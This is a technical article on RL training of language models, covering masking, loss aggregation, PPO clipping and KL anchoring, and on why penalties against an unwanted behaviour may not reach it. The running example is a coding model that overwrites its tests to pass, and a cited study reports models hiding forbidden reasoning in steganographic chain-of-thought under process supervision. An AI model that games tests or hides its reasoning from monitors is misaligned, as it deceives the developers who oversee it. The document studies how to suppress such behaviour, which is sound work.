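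*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops a response if the two policies differ too much at any single token. The threshold is the same at every length, so longer responses are more likely to cross it. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing it, the rule drops 5% of 500-token responses and 63% of 10,000-token ones.

TRL turns the DeepSeek-style mask off by default, but sampling with vLLM, a popular inference engine, turns on another mask automatically. This mask uses the ratio of a response's probability in the training engine to its probability in vLLM. It discards responses whose ratio is above three and multiplies the gradient of the rest by the ratio. Suppose the engines differ by about 0.01 nats per token, independently at each token. Responses of 500 tokens then almost never exceed the limit. At 20,000 tokens, about 7% do, and the gradient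 of a typical remaining response is scaled down to about a third.

The Swift training library leaves its version of DeepSeek's mask off unless the user sets a threshold, according to Swift's *training inference mismatch*. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library can optionally filter out single tokens that have moved too far from a reference distribution, which could include a penalised token that has already lost much of its probability.

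### The mask audit

The audit should start from the sampler's records, because the training batch no longer contains the groups a filter discarded. For every penalised episode, the trainer counts the tokens in the behaviour span that still have a nonzero mask after all filters have run. A count of zero means the penalty does not act directly on the behaviour, even if other tokens in the episode contribute to the gradient. Recording which rule removed each span makes the cause easier to find.

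The trainer should next compare the exclusion rates for penalised and other episodes. In the worked example, the filter removed 60 of 100 penalised episodes. If it removed 40 of the 400 others, the rates are 60% and 10%, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error of about 5 percentage points. Even if the rates were equal, the filter could still be removing every example of one form of the behaviour, so the trainer should also split the penalised episodes by length and by method of overwriting.

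Standard dashboards give only part of this information. TRL logs the share of truncated responses and the share of samples in groups with equal rewards, and Swift logs the fraction of samples that its correction for engine differences truncated or masked. These figures do not separate penalised episodes from the rest. When overlong filtering is on, TRL's entropy figure also excludes masked responses.

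Finally, the trainer passes one penalised episode through the real loss code and checks that the gradient is nonzero. Several details can spoil this test:

- A lone episode equals its group's mean and gets an advantage of zero, so the trainer has to set the advantage to −1 by hand.
- $\beta$ should be zero, because the KL term can produce a gradient even when the mask has removed the penalty.
- The trainer should read the gradient before the optimiser's step, since Adam's history can move the weights on its own.
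- A second run should mask everything except the behaviour span. Otherwise the opening remarks alone could make the gradient nonzero.

### What it costs to remove a mask

Removing a mask restores the penalties but can make training worse. The scores below are percentages on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students.

| Rule | Model | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong filtering (*DAPO*) | Qwen2.5-32B | 30 | 36 |
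| Dropping uniform groups (*DAPO*) | Qwen2.5-32B | 42 | 50 |
| Off-policy mask (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | 50.8 | 70.4 |
| Off-policy mask (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-9B | 70.4 | 77.5 |

DAPO added its techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on those already in place. The off-policy masks removed more than half of all responses during training, and accuracy still rose. None of these experiments measured a penalised behaviour, and a mask can improve mathematics scores while keeping penalised overwriting out of the gradient.

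Masking only responses with negative advantages may work worse than either masking both signs or not masking at all. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their mask this way, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 60.3% on AIME, compared with 75.6% when the mask covered both signs and 70.4% in a separate run with no such mask. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it scored 42.2% with the negative-only mask and 50.6% with the mask on both signs. DeepSeek's rule measures drift differently, so this isn't an exact test of it, but the results are a reason to try masking both signs.

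A narrower change is often enough. The trainer can keep overlong filtering for ordinary responses but exempt those that overwrote the tests, since the worry about punishing sound reasoning does not apply to them. Limiting the gradient of the exempted episodes to the behaviour span avoids penalising the rest of their text. If the loss averages over unmasked tokens, this also keeps the extra tokens few, so they only slightly reduce the weight of the others. For off-policy masks, taking fewer steps per batch keeps episodes closer to the current policy, so fewer cross the threshold. A replay with the exemption in place shows whether the long form of overwriting now loses probability, but checking whether training stays stable requires a longer run.

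## Penalties spread over long responses

GRPO gives every token of an episode the same advantage. Suppose the coding model writes 4,000 tokens and overwrites the tests in 20 of them. The update also penalises the other 3,980, including the model's summary of the problem and any legitimate code. The way the software adds up the loss over tokens sets the weight $w_i$ in the gradient, which determines how much of the penalty reaches the 20 tokens.

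### Three ways to add up the loss

The original GRPO divides each response's loss by the response's length, so the same behaviour gets a smaller penalty per token in a longer response. If one episode in a group of 16 overwrites the tests, its advantage is −3.87. Leaving out the factor of 1/16 that all responses share, each token then gets a weight of about −0.001 in a 4,000-token response and −0.01 in a 400-token one.

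DAPO sums the loss over all tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, usually the maximum response length. In the table, the other 15 responses are honest and 1,000 tokens long, this group is the whole batch, and Dr. GRPO's constant is 8,000.

| Loss divided by | Per token, 400-token version | Per token, 4,000-token version | Whole response, 400 tokens | Whole response, 4,000 tokens |
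|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each response's length | −0.0097 | −0.0010 | −3.87 | −3.87 |
| All tokens | −0.0040 | −0.0033 | −1.61 | −13.0 |
| A constant | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.19 | −1.94 |

AdamW largely cancels any factor that all gradients share, so sizes in different rows are not comparable. The relevant measure is the ratio of a penalised token's weight to an honest token's weight under the same rule. With division by length, this ratio is 37.5 in the short version and 3.75 in the long one. Under either of the other rules, it is 15 at both lengths.

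Dividing by the total number of tokens in the batch leaves a slight length effect, since a longer response raises that total. Hugging Face's TRL documentation says this rule reduces the length bias, while dividing by a constant removes it. In a large batch, one response hardly changes the total. But many trainers process a batch in pieces and add up the gradients, and Lambert warns that this can reverse the balance between short and long responses. If each piece holds one response and the software divides by the tokens in that piece, it is again dividing by response length. Logging the final coefficient of a few span tokens shows which rule the software applies.

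### The length bias and what recipes do about it

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified the length bias and proposed Dr. GRPO to remove it. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the policy gradient contains no division by length. Dividing by length gives short correct answers larger updates than long correct ones, and long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones. Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked.

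Dividing by length also encourages padding. A policy-gradient step raises the average of the number that multiplies the log-probability, which here is the advantage divided by the response length. For a penalised response, −3.87/4,000 is closer to zero than −3.87/400, so even after the model has overwritten the tests, the update favours a longer ending over a shorter one.

When Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this lengthening and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Since Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from length weighting. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes the same bias in a model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, shorter lists were more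 likely to have positive advantages, so dividing by length pushed the model towards finding fewer objects, and the project switched to dividing by a constant.

Newer recipes often weight all tokens in a group equally. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared dividing the loss by the number of tokens in each response, in the group and in the whole batch. Dividing by the group's tokens gave the highest projected final accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, although they conclude that such choices mostly affect how quickly a model learns. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also divides by the group's tokens, with responses that average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. A 20-token span makes up 0.015% of a 130,000-token response.

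Division by length is still in use, however. *ARLArena* (2026) lists it as one of the two most common rules for training agents, and Fontana and colleagues show that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses it. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu and colleagues found that equal token weights helped Qwen3-8B before instruction tuning, but that division by length did better on most datasets afterwards. Developers often penalise behaviours in models that are already instruction-tuned, so dropping division by length may reduce accuracy.

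Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to equal token weights because they let the longer side of a group (the responses with positive advantages or those with negative ones) dominate the update. In the table, the long overwriting response has a total weight of −13.0, against −1.61 for the short one. Their alternative averages over tokens within each side, then weights each side by its number of responses. Across four combinations of model and dataset, this gave the highest final accuracy in three, and equal token weights gave the lowest in three. Compared with division by length, it changed final accuracy by between about −0.2 and +2.1 percentage points.

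However, their method can bring the original problem back when the penalised behaviour is rare. If the overwriting response is the only one with a negative advantage, the average over the negative side covers that response alone, so each of its tokens gets −0.001 again.

According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the length bias does little harm in GRPO because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within a step. The bias is stronger in GSPO, a variant that uses one importance ratio for the whole response. The balance in GRPO is less reassuring when the penalised behaviour is a short span, because honest responses do not contain those 20 tokens and so cannot make up for a weak penalty on them.

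### The opening that responses share

Responses to the same problem often begin with the same words. Let all $G$ responses share their first $k$ tokens. At each of these positions, the text so far and the next token are identical, so the gradient of the log-probability is the same vector, $g_t$, in every response. At the first step on a batch, the reward part of the update to this opening is therefore

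$$\frac1G\left(\sum_{i=1}^{G}w_iA_i\right)\sum_{t=1}^{k}g_t.$$

If all weights equal $w$, the bracket is $w\sum_i A_i$, which is zero because the advantages add up to zero. The pushes cancel, as they should: an opening that every response shares cannot explain why some of them overwrote the tests. With division by length, the bracket becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{T_i}=G\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\frac1T\right),$$

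where $T_i$ is the length of response $i$. The covariance is positive when the better responses are shorter, and negative when they are longer. This is the remainder that Fontana and colleagues describe. Short successes push the opening up more than long ones do, and short failures push it down more than long ones do, so the opening's probability changes for reasons unrelated to its content.

Suppose 4 of 16 responses overwrite the tests and have advantages of −1.73, while the other 12 are honest and have advantages of +0.58. If the overwriting responses are 4,000 tokens long and the honest ones 400, the sum of each response's advantage divided by its length is +0.016, and the update reinforces the shared opening. If the lengths are swapped, the sum is −0.016, and the update makes the opening less likely.

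The effect is more troubling when only some responses share the opening. Suppose eight responses begin with "First I'll look at the test file" and four of them go on to overwrite the tests, a rate of one half compared with one quarter in the whole group. With equal weights, the advantages of these eight responses add up to −4.6, so the update makes the opening less likely. If each advantage is divided by the response's length, again 4,000 for responses that overwrite the tests and 400 for the others, the sum is +0.004. The update then reinforces an opening that leads to overwriting more often than average, even though every penalty has the right sign.

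### A weak penalty and a noisy one

Changing the divisor can strengthen a weak penalty, but it does not remove the noise from the rest of the response. Most of this noise comes from text unrelated to overwriting. Once the model has overwritten the tests, the words that follow usually cannot change whether the penalty applies. Penalising those words has no effect on average if the penalty's weight does not depend on response length, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient. In any single batch, it still moves their probabilities in a random direction.

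In a simple model, each of the 20 span tokens lowers the probability of overwriting by one unit, and every other token raises or lowers it by one unit at random. In a 4,000-token response, the span lowers the probability by 20 units, and the other tokens add noise with a standard deviation of 63 units. In a 400-token response, that standard deviation is only 19.5. The trainer therefore needs about ten times as many long episodes as short ones to measure the effect with the same precision. Real tokens don't have equal or independent effects, but the noise will usually still grow with length.

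Giving the whole response a larger weight multiplies the 20 and the 63 by the same factor. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes higher gradient variance as the tradeoff for Dr. GRPO's lower bias. To check whether the penalty is weak or noisy, the trainer can repeat the update from the same checkpoint, each time with a freshly sampled batch. If the span's log-probability barely changes with any batch, the penalty is weak. If it falls sharply with some batches and rises with others, the penalty is noisy, and larger batches or a narrower penalty should help.

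### Penalising only part of the response

Developers can concentrate the penalty on the tokens where the penalised behaviour occurs. *MiMo-V2.6* multiplies the negative advantage by a factor above 1 on tokens that break the required format or make a faulty tool call, and reduces the penalty on the response's other tokens to compensate. In a 4,000-token response, a factor of 20 would raise a 20-token span's share of the penalty from 0.5% to 10%, and the other tokens would keep about 90% of their original penalty. The method only strengthens an existing penalty, so it has no effect on an overwriting episode whose advantage is positive.

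Evidence from mathematics suggests that a uniform penalty also hits a good deal of useful text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong answers and found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of them. On average, these correct beginnings made up 34% of an answer's steps. On 8 of 30 competition problems, the model failed in all 32 attempts but found a correct solution when it continued from the correct part of a failed one. (It had up to 1,024 such continuations per problem, so some of these successes may be due to the extra attempts.)

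Liu, Yu and colleagues use a process reward model, a separate model that scores individual steps, only to find the first error. They avoid using its scores directly as rewards because such scores are often biased. Their method gives partial credit to text before the error and none to what follows. Across several mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3 models trained this way did better than models trained on final answers alone or with earlier step-level methods.

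For a penalised behaviour, the boundary is harder to place. A detector that marks only the overwriting command will not penalise the decision to overwrite if the model made it earlier, in its reasoning. A method that credits everything before the marked span would reinforce that decision. Marking too much is also risky, because if the span includes the command that reads the test file, a penalty 20 times as strong will discourage a step that honest solutions need.

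A precisely placed penalty can also target the wrong thing. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025), the trainer penalised exactly the reasoning tokens that matched forbidden strings, and the models learned to encode the forbidden content in other words. In an early version that added the task score and a language score, the model did not attempt the task and wrote random tokens that avoided the forbidden names.

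By contrast, *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some tokens of a good response more credit than others, but penalises every token of a bad response equally. The penalty therefore always covers the decision, but is subject to the dilution and noise described above. Direct evidence on unwanted behaviours is still limited. *BALTO* (2026), which applies token-level training to hallucination, describes token-level rewards for that purpose as underexplored.

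Confining the penalty to the span leaves nothing to offset the positive advantages of other responses that share the same opening, so the update reinforces that opening. The same happens when a filter masks a penalised episode. A safer first step is to keep the penalty on everything up to the end of the span and remove it only from the text afterwards. This reduces noise while still penalising the decision that led to the behaviour. It doesn't suit behaviour that the model can later undo, for instance by restoring the original tests before it finishes.

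### Comparing the span with the rest

The trainer can run a first test with the existing log of re-scored episodes. For each penalised episode, the trainer computes the average change per token before, inside and after the span, and subtracts the change in honest episodes of similar length. The comparison should use tokens with similar starting probabilities, because tokens that the policy was nearly certain to write hardly change in probability wherever they appear. The trainer should also average the first few span tokens separately, since learning may concentrate there.

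Suppose the total log-probability of a 4,000-token episode and that of a 400-token episode each fall by 0.40 nats. If the drop is spread evenly across tokens, the 20-token span falls by 0.002 nats in the long episode and 0.02 in the short one. The penalty has therefore barely changed the probability of the behaviour in the long episode, even though the totals match. Changes this small need to be averaged over many episodes. If spans in short episodes consistently fall further than similar spans in long ones, division by length is a likely cause. However, episodes in the same batch share weights, so a penalty on the short ones may also lower the probability of the spans in the long ones and hide part of the difference.

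Replaying the update gives a cleaner answer. Besides the unchanged replay, the trainer runs two more, and in both sets the overwriting episodes' weights to zero outside the span:

- One keeps the span's original weight of −0.001 per token.
- The other puts the whole episode's weight on the span, which comes to −0.19 per token for 20 tokens.

If the software divides by the number of unmasked tokens, masking all but 20 of the 4,000 tokens changes the divisor from 4,000 to 20, which turns the first of these replays into the second. All other episodes should keep their original weights.

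If the span's probability falls about as far at −0.001 as in the unchanged replay, and much further at −0.19, the penalty was too diluted. If it falls further at −0.001 than in the unchanged replay, the penalties on the surrounding text were counteracting the one on the span. If it falls less, those penalties were helping, perhaps because the surrounding text contains the decision to overwrite, and the trainer should widen the span before confining the penalty to it. If the probability hardly falls even at −0.19, the span's tokens may be close to certain by the time the model reaches them, and the trainer should look for an earlier point where an honest continuation was still likely.

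## Ratio clipping and penalised tokens

A penalty can have the right sign and enough weight at the first step on a batch but stop having an effect a step or two later. PPO's clipping, which GRPO inherits, can cause this because it limits how far one batch of samples can lower a penalised token's probability.

### The objective when the advantage is negative

Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order, so when the advantage is negative, the minimum in PPO's objective is the term with the larger ratio:

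$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)=A\,\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon)\qquad\text{for }A<0.$$

The upper limit has dropped out. Since $\nabla\rho=\rho\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

$$\begin{cases}A\,\rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta & \text{if }\rho\ge 1-\varepsilon,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if }\rho<1-\varepsilon.\end{cases}$$

The ratio therefore scales the gradient and can also set it to zero, as *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out. For an overwriting token with an advantage of −1.73 and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the coefficient is −1.56 at a ratio of 0.9 and zero at 0.79. If the token has become more likely since sampling, the coefficient grows in magnitude, to −2.60 at a ratio of 1.5 and −8.65 at a ratio of 5.

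A trainer who wants to remove a behaviour would welcome a stronger penalty on tokens that have moved the wrong way, but without an upper bound a few tokens can dominate the update. *Dual clipping*, which Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, trace to a 2020 paper on game-playing agents, adds a bound $c$ above 1. For negative advantages the objective becomes

$$A\,\min\big(\max(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon),\,c\big),$$

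which is constant once the ratio exceeds $c$. The training framework verl uses $c=3$. Liu and Chen give the example of a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, where PPO's term is −5 and dual clipping's is −3. The −3 is only the value of the objective, and the gradient there is zero. A penalised token whose probability has more than tripled since sampling gets no penalty at all.

### When clipping acts

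*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a trainer can enable clipping without it ever taking effect, because every ratio is 1 at the first step on fresh samples. This happens when training takes one step per batch and the sampling and training engines compute the same token probabilities.

Some trainers take several steps per batch by passing over the same episodes repeatedly, so each penalised token gets several pushes until its ratio crosses the limit. Others split the batch into mini-batches and use each episode once. A penalised token then gets a single push, and clipping cancels it only if earlier mini-batches have already lowered the token's probability by 20%.

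When samples are stale, the effect of clipping depends on which policy supplies the ratio's denominator. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on number puzzles for 40 steps without ever updating the sampler's weights. Their PPO used the trainer's weights at the start of each batch as the denominator. The ratio therefore excluded the policy's movement since sampling, so clipping could not respond to it, and accuracy fell to zero with or without clipping. If the denominator instead comes from the weights that generated the samples, clipping removes the gradient for a penalised token that has lost 20% of its probability since sampling, even at the first step.

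Differences between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities can affect clipping when the ratio's denominator is the probability recorded by the sampler. In the same experiments, a sampler with 8-bit weights differed from the trainer by about 0.02 nats per token, a tenth of the difference needed to trigger clipping. Single tokens can differ by much more, and Li and colleagues cite an observation that this noise pushes tokens with negative advantages out of the clipping range. Clipping then removes the penalty on those tokens even though no update has lowered their probability.

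### How far one batch can lower a token

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, clipping removes the gradient that lowers a penalised token's log-probability once it has fallen by $-\ln 0.8=0.223$ nats in a batch. Suppose a single token decides whether the coding model overwrites the tests, and that token starts with probability 0.5. Reducing its probability to 0.001 requires a fall of 6.2 nats, which takes about 28 batches even if every batch reaches the limit. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\varepsilon$, including the 0.12 and 0.28 that *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares with the standard 0.2.

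| $\varepsilon$ | Lowest ratio | Fall per batch (nats) | Batches from 0.5 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.128 | 49 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 28 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.329 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 9 |

The clipping limit applies to each token separately. If the model could abandon the behaviour at any of the 20 tokens in the span, one batch could lower the span's log-probability by up to 4.5 nats. Clipping slows a penalty's effect most when the behaviour depends on one or two tokens.

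Few tokens reach a clipping limit in an ordinary run. *CE-GPPO* (2025) found that the tokens outside the clipping range mostly have low probabilities. This may be because, under the two-action formula, a push of the same size changes the log-probability of a token with probability 0.05 about 90 times as much as that of a token with probability 0.9. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that a single fixed range clips unlikely tokens too often.

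*Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) found that the tokens that often hit the lower limit were in low-entropy positions, where the model is nearly sure what to write, and that most were formatting or useless code. This is compatible with the previous finding, because the model sometimes samples an unlikely token at a position where it strongly favours another. As the penalty works, the token that begins the overwriting becomes one of these unlikely tokens, so clipping may interfere more often late in training than early on.

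### Why the limit is soft

Clipping depends on the ratio before a step and does not limit the size of the step. A penalised token at a ratio of 0.81 still contributes its full gradient, so the step may take its ratio well below the clipping threshold of 0.8.

Clipping also removes only the token's own contribution to the gradient. Other tokens still update the shared weights, which can lower the clipped token's probability further or raise it again. If these updates lift its ratio back above 0.8, the token's penalty contributes to the gradient again.

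Momentum carries the token further too. Fontana and colleagues consider a run in which clipping suddenly removes the whole reward gradient. Adam's running averages then shrink at their own rates, and the size of the $k$-th step after that point, relative to the last step before it, is about

$$\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt{\beta_2}}\right)^{k},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the decay rates for the gradient and its square. At 0.9 and 0.95, the first step keeps about 92% of its former size and the fifth about two thirds. With $\beta_2=0.999$, another common setting, the figures are 90% and 59%, the same as for plain gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9.

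Clipping rarely removes every token's gradient at once, so new gradients usually mix with the old momentum. The old momentum lowers the probability of the overwriting token only if recent gradients pointed that way. But momentum spreads most of a gradient's effect over later steps, so a penalty from the first step can keep lowering the token's probability after clipping has blocked any new penalty.

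### What other clipping rules do to a penalised token

Several rules from 2025 and 2026 change the limits. The table gives the gradient coefficient for a penalised token with an advantage of −1 at four ratios, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $c=3$. The dynamic rule's limits depend on the token's probability when it was sampled, which is 0.1 here.

| Rule | Ratio 0.6 | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 5 |
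|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | 0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −5 |
| Dual clipping | 0 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Bounds in all four regions | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-preserving clipping | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −5 |
| Dynamic bounds | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −5 |
| No lower limit | −0.6 | −0.9 | −1.5 | −5 |

*Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces gradient-preserving clipping and argues that ordinary clipping makes a model sample similar bad responses repeatedly before it corrects itself. The rule keeps the gradient of a clipped penalised token at a fixed weight of $1-\varepsilon$. This is stronger than removing the lower limit, because without a limit the weight would shrink with the ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, the coefficient is −0.8 instead of −0.1. On mathematics and programming, the rule did better than GRPO with a raised upper limit, but it also restores the gradients of rewarded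 tokens, so the comparison does not show what the penalties contributed.

Dynamic bounds, from Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, give unlikely tokens more room. The lowest allowed ratio is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{\max\!\left(1-\frac{4\varepsilon}{q},\,0\right)},$$

where $q$ is the token's probability at sampling. For any $q$ below $4\varepsilon$ this is 0.5, so the token can lose half its probability per batch. The formula comes from requiring $|(\rho-1)\rho q|\le\varepsilon$, which holds for every ratio below 1 when $q$ is that small. The 0.5 is thus a result of replacing a negative square root term with zero, and the principle behind the rule would set no lower limit for these tokens. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the full method averaged 45.2% on three mathematics competitions against 41.6% for GRPO. It includes two other changes, but Yang and colleagues found that the bounds alone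 also beat GRPO.

Liu and Chen's rule bounds the ratio on both sides for both signs of advantage, and it is the one most likely to weaken a penalty on unwanted behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and measured average accuracy on three competitions. A cap on penalised tokens that had become more likely accounted for most of the gain:

| Rule | Average accuracy | At least one success in 64 attempts |
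|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual clipping, $c=3$ | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| GRPO plus the cap on penalised tokens | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| GRPO plus the floor on rewarded tokens | 32.6% | 61.9% |
| Bounds in all four regions | 38.3% | 70.3% |

Among tokens whose probability ratio fell outside 0.8 to 1.2, 47% were penalised tokens that had become more likely and 26% were penalised tokens that had become less likely. In a wrong mathematical answer, many of the tokens that became more likely were probably sound steps, so removing their penalty helps. But the rule also removes the penalty from an overwriting command that has become 50% more likely, even though that command should still be penalised.

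Liu and Chen attribute GRPO's loss of entropy to a few extreme ratios, as high as 40, but their own results make ratios between 1.2 and 3 seem a more likely cause. Dual clipping at 3 removes the gradient at the extreme ratios, yet entropy still ended at 0.032, compared with 0.036 for GRPO and 0.39 for their rule.

GSPO's single ratio for the whole response is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *UP*, write as:

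$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

The limits are much tighter. Liu and Chen used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0004, so a 500-token response loses its whole penalty after its log-probability falls by a total of 0.2 nats, and a 4,000-token response after 1.6 nats. If the entire fall comes from one token, that token can drop to a fifth of its earlier probability in the longer response. But a fall of 0.001 nats per token across the response removes the penalty at any length, even if overwriting is as likely as before. Yang and colleagues found that GSPO clipped more than 11% of tokens on one model and more than 15% on another, far more than token-level rules did. GSPO still averaged 60.2% on five mathematics benchmarks in Fan and colleagues' comparison, against 55.8% for GRPO.

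*EPIC* (2026) uses an intermediate ratio, which covers the text up to and including the current token. A change in the probability of the opening can therefore determine whether the penalty on a later command still applies. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* describes soft gates that weaken the gradient gradually as the ratio moves away from 1, so the penalty does not stop suddenly.

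### The case for limiting penalties

The clearest evidence for a lower limit on the ratio comes from training on very stale samples. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) made 1,024 updates on each large set of samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With the usual limits, clipping removed more and more of the gradient and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly and then collapsed. Before the collapse, the average ratio of penalised tokens dropped sharply, while in stable runs it stayed near 1.

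Tian and colleagues then looked for the updates that caused the collapse. They marked penalised tokens whose ratio had fallen below 0.0001, a drop of more than 9.2 nats in log-probability. Masking only these tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the text after them did. The policy had almost stopped producing the openings of those responses, but training kept updating it on the text that followed. Their final method drops any response that contains such a token. It averaged 48.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for GRPO on equally stale samples and 47.3% for GRPO with four updates per set.

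The probability of a penalised command may be able to fall by much more than 20% per batch, provided the trainer excludes the text after the command from the loss.

Fan and colleagues report a faster failure when they removed clipping for both signs of advantage, with the gradient and the KL divergence surging within 25 steps. However, their test also removed the ratio from the gradient, so updates kept pushing a penalised token down at full strength however unlikely it had become. If they had removed the lower limit but kept the ratio, the push would have weakened as the token became less likely. Su and colleagues kept a nearly full push on clipped penalised tokens and saw stable training, so other differences between the two setups probably matter too.

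Tighter limits don't always make training more stable. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) found that clipping penalised tokens more aggressively did not improve stability, and that restricting penalties on unlikely tokens raised entropy and caused collapse. In Liu and Chen's runs, reducing all four limits to 0.1 made training crash. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) helps explain the disagreement. When the lower limit acts more often, entropy rises, which helps a policy that is becoming too narrow but harms one that is becoming too random. The trainer should check the run's entropy before deciding which way to move the limit.

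### Checking the behaviour span

At every optimiser step, the trainer logs the share of span tokens in penalised episodes that have a ratio below $1-\varepsilon$ and, with dual clipping, the share that have a ratio above $c$. The first share counts tokens that have already become less likely, and the second counts tokens that have become more likely but are no longer penalised. Both shares should be zero at the first step on a batch. If they aren't, the samples are stale or the engines compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

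The overall clipped fraction on a dashboard is too coarse to show whether clipping has removed the penalty. If one of 16 responses overwrites the tests in 20 tokens and each response has 1,000 tokens, clipping the entire span adds only 0.125 percentage points. Even within the span, a clipped fraction of 5% is a single token, which may be the one that matters. Weighting each token in the span by one minus its probability gives a better idea of how much of the penalty clipping has removed, because near-certain tokens contribute little even when they aren't clipped.

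To test whether the lower limit is weakening the penalty, the trainer replays all the steps on one batch twice, once with the limit and once without it. Replaying only the first step would show no difference. Setting the lower $\varepsilon$ to 1 removes the limit, because a ratio can't be negative. The upper limit and dual clipping stay unchanged. If the span's log-probability falls by, for example, 0.25 nats with the limit and 0.60 without it, the limit is weakening the penalty. If it falls by 0.25 in both replays, the cause is something else. If many span tokens had ratios above $c$, another replay with a larger $c$ shows whether dual clipping was reducing the penalty on them.

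The trainer should score the honest episodes in each replay as well, because removing the limit also strengthens the penalties on tokens in those episodes. A replay of one batch can't rule out a later collapse like the one Tian and colleagues saw.

When clipping is the cause, sampling more often is a safer first remedy than removing the limit for every token. For example, the trainer can replace four steps on one batch of 4,096 responses with one step on each of four batches of 1,024. The number of samples and updates stays the same, and every ratio starts at 1, but the trainer has to copy the weights to the sampler four times as often. If that is too slow, it can loosen the lower limit only for tokens in the behaviour span.

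## How the reference model holds a behaviour in place

Clipping limits how far one batch can move a penalised token's probability, and the limit resets with each batch. The KL anchor acts throughout the run, and it pulls a behaviour's rate up more strongly the further that rate falls below the reference model's. The behaviour can therefore level off above zero even when its penalty has the right sign and reaches the right tokens.

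### The optimum under an anchor

For one prompt, the anchored trainer maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the total is 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Solving this for $R(y)$ and substituting it into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result similarly and notes that physicists and control theorists knew this exponential form long before language-model researchers rediscovered it.

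Suppose the penalty is the only difference in reward between responses that overwrite the tests and responses that don't. The common reward cancels, and

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\;e^{-c/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the rate of overwriting. If the reference model overwrites the tests in 20% of responses, its odds are 0.25. With $c=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum multiplies them by $e^{-10}$, which leaves a rate of about 0.001%. With $\beta=0.5$ the factor is only $e^{-2}$, and 3.3% remains. The table gives the residual rate for a penalty of 1.

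| $\beta$ | Reference rate 1% | Reference rate 20% | Reference rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005% | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 3.3% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.37% | 8.4% | 60% |

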